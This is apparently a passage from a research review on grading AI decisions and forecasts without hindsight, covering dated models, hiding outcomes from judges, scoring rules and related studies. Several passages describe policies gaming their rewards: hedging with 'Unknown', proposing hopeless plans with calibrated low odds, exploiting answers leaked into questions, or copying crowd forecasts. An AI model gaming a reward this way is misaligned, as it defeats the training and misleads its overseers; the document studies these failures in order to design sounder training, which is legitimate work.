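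Both DatedGPT models are weak in absolute terms. Every model in the series scores between 23% and 26% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge on which guessing would score 25%. On a test of following instructions, the 2024 model meets all of a prompt's requirements only about 35% of the time, so a model like this cannot reliably apply a marking scheme to a business plan.

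The obstacle to training better models with a recent cutoff is mainly money. A large developer could train a far better model on text up to 2019, because plenty of it exists. Text up to 1913 or 1930 is scarce. Talkie-1930, with 13 billion weights, is about as good at choosing sensible endings for short passages as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion. Some of that gap comes from the test's modern English. When Luo and colleagues had a set of the passages rewritten in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and a modern Qwen model's fell from 66% to 54%.

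#### Speaking for the past

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares how well Talkie-1930 and large modern models answer questions as a person of the time might have. Its 866 questions come from 187 English texts published between 1831 and 1930. In one, the model has to say, as an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922, how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. The historian's real answer was that Indians had taken the initiative before Macaulay wrote his famous memorandum. A wrong option, taken from a British government report of 1882, gives Macaulay the credit.

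In the main test, the models wrote their own answers and a Claude model compared them with the originals. The last column shows the average distance between the style and the intended date, where a positive number means the style was too modern.

| Model | Missing phrases and sentences | Writing in a role | Knowledge and reasoning | Style error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, instruction-tuned | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | +12.6 years |
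| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | +79.1 years |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | +6.6 years |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | +4.0 years |

The result changes when the models choose among given answers. Underwood and colleagues measured the probability that seven models with public weights gave each answer, and Talkie-1930 did best. Before instruction tuning, it gave the highest probability to the right missing text in 39.5% of cases, compared with 10.8% for a modern Qwen model with 72 billion weights. Much of this gap is due to style, since a modern model can give a higher probability to a wrong answer in modern English than to a right one in Victorian English.

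None of these scores measures hindsight. GPT-6 Astra can write convincingly as somebody in 1884 and still know how the businesses of 1884 ended, and the test does not show whether that knowledge would change a grade. The most relevant part of the test is 62 direct questions that check whether a model declines to give information nobody had yet. A plain date instruction also works fairly well on direct questions like these.

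Talkie-1930 is poor at putting its knowledge into written answers, so an organiser may learn more by comparing the probabilities it gives to two verdicts, such as "the plan was prudent" and "the plan was reckless". This method has not been tested on decisions. The style errors show that a cutoff sets only the latest date covered by a model's training text. Talkie-1930 was trained on a century of text and leans towards the last decades of it, so the file given to a dated judge has to state the year.

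#### Using an older model

The simplest dated model is an ordinary one released before the outcome, because the organiser doesn't have to train anything. The options for the restaurant plan are poor, though. He et al. list GPT-2's cutoff as February 2019, which is early enough, but GPT-2 only continues text and is no better suited to judging than DatedGPT.

DatedGPT can still help measure hindsight bias in judgments of older decisions. An organiser could have the 2019 and 2024 models grade the same plans from 2020 and check whether the 2024 model gives the failed plans lower grades than the 2019 model does. But grades from such small models may be mostly noise, so it would take many plans to find a difference.

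This approach is much more promising for recent decisions. For example, gpt-oss-120b was released too early to have learned the result of a plan made in September 2025 and completed in the summer of 2026. It is far more capable than any model in the dated series, but its training text ends more than a year before the plan was made, so the file has to supply the news from that gap.

Such a model becomes useful for longer plans as it ages, provided somebody still has it. Companies can withdraw closed models, but an organisation that expects to review this year's decisions in 2030 can download the weights of a good open model now and keep them unchanged until then.

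## Using the outcome in training while hiding it from the judge

A dated model, or any model released before the outcome, can grade a decision without knowing how it turned out. But a developer training a policy (the model whose plans or forecasts the judge grades) may still want to use the outcome, because it is evidence that nobody had at decision time. The developer can use the outcome in training and still hide it from the judge by separating three roles.

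| Role | Information set | Policy's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Sees it | Writes it | Hidden |
| Judge | Sees it | Sees it | Hidden |
| Scorer | Does not need it | Sees only a stated probability or short answer | Sees it |

The judge grades the reasoning, the scorer compares any checkable prediction with what happened, and the developer trains the policy on the grade, the score or both. The scorer's result must not reach the judge. The judge also has to be a separate model with fixed weights. Training on outcomes can teach the policy what happened, and a judge that shared the policy's weights would learn it too.

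### When the outcome is enough

A stated probability needs no judge, because a formula can score it. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula that gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating the probability it really believes. The Brier score is one. If an event has probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can change only the first part, which is zero when p = q. Exaggerating a 70% chance to 90% makes the score worse by 0.04 on average.

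This assumes that the scorer records the outcomes correctly. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1 to 5% when a language model with a search tool looks up the answers. If 3% of the recorded answers are wrong, events with a true probability of 99% will seem to happen only 96% of the time, and a forecaster who says 96% will score better than one who honestly says 99%.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) extends this kind of scoring to short answers. One question asks who will become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. The policy names someone and gives a probability q that the name is right. It earns 1 − (1 − q)² if the name is right and −q² if it is wrong. When trained on this reward alone, the policy answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, since a correct guess made with 10% confidence earned only 0.19. Adding one point for every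 correct answer cut this to about 4%. The extra point does not depend on q, so the policy still does best by stating its real confidence.

Chandak and colleagues leave out long forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them, and plans are even harder to grade. A policy could propose a hopeless plan, give it a 1% chance of success and earn an almost perfect Brier score, because the score rewards accurate probabilities rather than good plans. Rewarding success instead would mostly reward luck. An answer key of good decisions would avoid this, but Helzner could not produce a credible one for his insurance cases because experts are expensive and disagree, so plans need a judge.

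Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) object in *Future-as-Label* that a model used as a judge only re-evaluates information the policy already had, so the judge's biases can pass into the policy. An outcome adds new evidence. This is a good reason to prefer the outcome for forecasts, but for a single plan the new evidence is only one success or failure.

### Two plans and a leaking judge

An invented example shows what happens when the outcome reaches the judge. Plan A succeeds with probability 0.7 and plan B with probability 0.4, independently of each other. The judge knows both probabilities but also sees the results, and scores each plan as

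score = (1 − w) × probability of success + w × result

where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and w is the weight the judge gives to the result. With w = 0.5, the scores are as follows.

| What happens | Share of pairs | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 28% | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Only A succeeds | 42% | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Only B succeeds | 12% | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Both fail | 18% | 0.35 | 0.20 |

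B, the worse plan, can score higher only when A fails and B succeeds. Even then, B's score of 0.4(1 − w) + w exceeds A's 0.7(1 − w) only if w is greater than 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. A judge with a smaller leak would always rank these two plans correctly.

Over many fresh cases, the average scores are also correct, at 0.70 for A and 0.40 for B, whatever the value of w, so the leak only adds noise. With w = 0.5, the difference between the two scores averages 0.30 with a standard deviation of about 0.34, so a hundred independent pairs would clearly show that A is better. The averages are correct only if the judge treats successes and failures evenly. If it penalized failure too heavily, the policy would learn to avoid risky plans with large potential gains, and more cases would not correct that.

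Repeated training on one case is much worse. Suppose A failed and B succeeded, and the developer trains on this pair a hundred times. B gets 0.70 and A gets 0.35 every time, so the luck in that one outcome never averages out, and the policy learns to prefer whatever suited the way events turned out. A proper scoring rule does not prevent this. If an event had a 70% chance and happened, repeated training on it pushes the forecast towards 100%.

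The same chance event can also affect many cases. If a developer trained a policy on the results of 500 restaurant plans from January 2020, the pandemic would have affected all 500. Paleka and colleagues describe this problem in tests of forecasters. If many questions about 2025 depend on who won the 2024 American election, a forecaster who assumes one winner has about an even chance of an excellent score, and may beat a forecaster who allows for both. They recommend testing over several periods with different starting dates. Training cases should be spread out in the same way.

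### Training on resolved events

Turtel and colleagues at Lightning Rod Labs trained the language model Qwen3-32B on events whose outcomes were already known. For each event, they froze a collection of news at a date t and wrote a yes-or-no question using only articles from before t. The model read articles from before t and stated a probability. Gemini 2.5 Flash then looked up the answer in later sources. Because Gemini did not see the forecast, its mistakes add noise to the training, but the trained model cannot learn to write forecasts that influence Gemini's answer.

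The reward was the *logarithmic score*, another proper scoring rule. It is ln p if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it did not, so it penalises confident mistakes severely. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 99% scores −4.6, while a forecast of 50% scores −0.7. The policy made four forecasts for each event, and training favoured those that scored above their average. With batches of 32 events and apparently 160 steps, training would have used each of the 5,120 events once, which avoids the problem of repeating a case.

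| Mean Brier score | 293 Metaculus questions | 500 generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| The same, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.226 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.198 |

The trained model did better than an untrained one about seven times its size. Averaging away noise cannot explain this, because taking the median of seven forecasts hardly helped.

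The protection against leaks is less complete than Turtel and colleagues suggest. They rely on publishers' stated publication times, so an article could contain later edits. They also state that every training event resolved after Qwen3's knowledge cutoff, but Chandak and colleagues report that Qwen3 has no official cutoff. Its developers released the weights in April 2025, after the training forecasts (July 2024 to January 2025) and the first test forecasts (February 2025), so the weights could already have contained some outcomes. Before this training, the model scored almost the same as a forecaster who always says 50%, so it made little use of any such memory, but the training could have taught it to use more.

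Chandak and colleagues used the release date as their cutoff for testing. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on events up to April 2025 and tested it on 302 questions from May to August, drawn from different news outlets. The model searched fixed monthly copies of news pages and could read only articles published at least a month before the question's resolution date. After training, its stated probabilities scored better than those of the much larger gpt-oss-120b.

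The month's margin is a sensible precaution, but it depends on an accurate resolution date. News outlets sometimes report an event late, so an article from a month before the recorded date could already contain the answer. For the test questions, Chandak and colleagues searched for the earliest date on which the answer was known. They skipped this for the training questions because of the cost.

Their questions also came from the articles that reported the outcomes, and more than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer word for word. A language model rewrote or rejected about 90% of these, and a search for the exact answer removed the rest. A leak in training can damage the policy as well as inflate its test score. Training on 30,000 generated questions without this cleaning made the policy worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for the answer in the question.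 Training with the leaks removed improved the policy, and training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter improved it more.

#### When one training question answers another

Even if every question is clean, an early training question can reveal the answer to a later one. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a policy that trains on "Who will win the election?" and then on "Who will win the primaries?" Once it has learned who won the election, it can infer that the same person won their party's primary. Sorting the questions by date avoids this, but the policy has then already trained on events from shortly before each question, so it practises only short-range forecasting. Paleka and colleagues would prefer a method that penalises memorising particular events, but they do not have one.

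Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training in date order and in random order, which is some evidence that the problem was small in their data. However, they compared the two on 207 questions from after the training period, so the comparison cannot show whether the policy used one training outcome to answer another training question. The risk remains for anyone training on long-range plans, because a policy that has trained on restaurant results from April 2020 cannot then write a plan for January 2020 using only what was knowable at the time.

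### Grading before the outcome exists

The surest way to hide an outcome is to record the forecast or grade before the outcome occurs. The forecasting tests ForecastBench and FutureX keep adding questions about events that are still open and score the forecasts later. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea for training. Each day its system collects about 2,000 possible questions from 72 websites and keeps 500. At 8 p.m. the policy searches the web and states a probability for events due the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84 to 85°F. The system stores the forecast and the searches behind it. At 8:30 p.m. the next day, it looks up the answers, calculates the rewards and updates the policy.

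Three open-weight models improved over successive rounds of this training. The policy can search the live web freely, because pages about the outcome do not exist yet. However, training has to wait for the outcomes. A one-day delay is practical, but it limits the training to events that resolve overnight, from which a model learns little about opening restaurants. Forecasts further ahead require waiting months or years, which is the delay that makes backtests attractive.

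Some tests shorten the wait for outcomes by comparing a model's forecasts with those of a human crowd. ForecastBench does this for questions that are still open, but Paleka and colleagues point out that a model can copy the crowd's forecast, just as it can copy a market price.

A judge of plans has the advantage that its grade does not depend on the outcome, so it can grade a plan on the day the policy writes it, and the developer can train on that grade at once. The scorer can check the judge only once the outcomes are known. If the judge also states each plan's probability of success, the scorer can then test those probabilities with a proper scoring rule. About 70% of the plans to which the judge gave 70% should succeed. With a hundred such plans, however, chance alone could move the observed share by about 9 percentage points either way, so detecting a modest error in the judge's probabilities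 would take many more plans.

Hiding the outcome from a judge is not enough to make it a good judge. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), a model was given the goal and the available tools and graded written plans from 0 to 3, looking for flaws in the plan itself. A separate judge received the record of what the agent did and graded how faithfully the agent followed the plan. On 134 simulated household tasks, the grades for plan quality hardly predicted success. The 20 reported correlations range from −0.06 to 0.18, and 11 are negative.

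Some of this weakness is unavoidable. If half of all plans resemble plan A and half resemble plan B, even a perfect judge that gives each plan its true probability of success will have a correlation of only 0.30 with the results, because they depend so much on luck. Execution also matters. With DeepSeek-V4, plans carried out by a general-purpose agent received an average grade of 2.84 but succeeded 48% of the time, while a method that tried several plans and chose the best attempt received 2.53 and succeeded 91% of the time. Still, correlations around zero suggest that this judge's grades reflected little of what affected success, so they would be a poor reward for training a policy on these tasks.

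### What the judge still needs to see

An organiser worried about leaks can also withhold too much from the judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured how well language-model judges find errors in answers with and without the source documents. In one case, a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the answer claimed that the supplied passages did not give one. A judge that saw only the answer found no error in three attempts. When the same judge saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

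In one set of tests, a stronger model did not make up for missing evidence. The most capable judge had an F1 score of 0.217 out of 1 without the source, while a mid-tier judge had 0.336 with it. In another set, three judges averaged 57 to 59% across faulty and sound items without the source and 78 to 80% with it, where guessing would give 50%.

Acting on such a judge's feedback can make answers worse. When a model was given a list of instructions to follow, its first answers met 84% of them. After it revised them using feedback from a judge who had not seen the task, they met 70%. Telling the model to revise without giving it feedback raised the figure to 87%. Feedback from a judge who saw the user's request but not the specific requirements lowered the figure nearly as much as feedback from the judge who saw neither. A policy trained on an ill-informed judge's grades could get worse similarly,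 though Kumar and colleagues tested revision, not training.

These experiments withheld source material, not outcomes, so they support giving the judge the whole information set but not showing it what happened next. They also come from a company, Hosho, and only 32 of the 81 predictions it tested met the standard it had set in advance. The basic finding is still plausible, because a reader can't spot a contradiction with a document they haven't seen.

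In the same tests, showing the judge only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the judge's ability to find errors, and placing the source among ten irrelevant documents reduced that ability slightly. An organiser may therefore be able to shorten a long file, provided that whoever picks the relevant passages does not know the outcome.

### Chance results in the policy's notes

Outcomes can also influence an agent's later decisions through notes, without any change to its weights. Some agents write a lesson after each task and read it before the next. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether such lessons pass on chance results. He invented 256 recurring tasks, such as exporting sales records, each with two tools. In one task, the first tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the second in 145. One more failure would lower the first tool's success rate only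 from 84.2% to 83.8%, so it would still be clearly better.

A model read about a run in which the better tool failed by chance, then wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model saw the lesson, the latest failure and the full record of both tools, and chose a tool for the next run. Across 11 models, the fresh sessions picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The effect resembles outcome bias in people.

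The models differed widely. Qwen 3.8 Max picked the worse tool 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The effect was also much smaller on tasks where failures were described in the record as independent one-off events. On the other tasks, switching tools is easier to defend, since a recent failure might mean that the tool has broken. Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no effect, perhaps because the record contained evidence against using it again.

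One likely cause is the instruction for writing lessons, which Nakayashiki took from an existing system, ReasoningBank. After a failure, it tells the model to work out why the attempt failed and how to prevent that, which implies that something was wrong with the decision. Adding three sentences that told the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand lowered the rate to 7.5%. Using one instruction after both successes and failures, with an option to recommend no change, lowered it to 3.1%. Neither remedy worked for every model, and Nakayashiki did not test whether either one would also stop an agent from learning that a tool really had broken.

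In both remedies, the model that wrote the lesson still saw the outcome. A developer could instead have the lesson written by a judge who sees only the information set and the decision, and let the scorer update the tool's success record separately. A chance failure would then count as one more failure in 241 runs, and the judge would not write a lesson advising the agent to switch.
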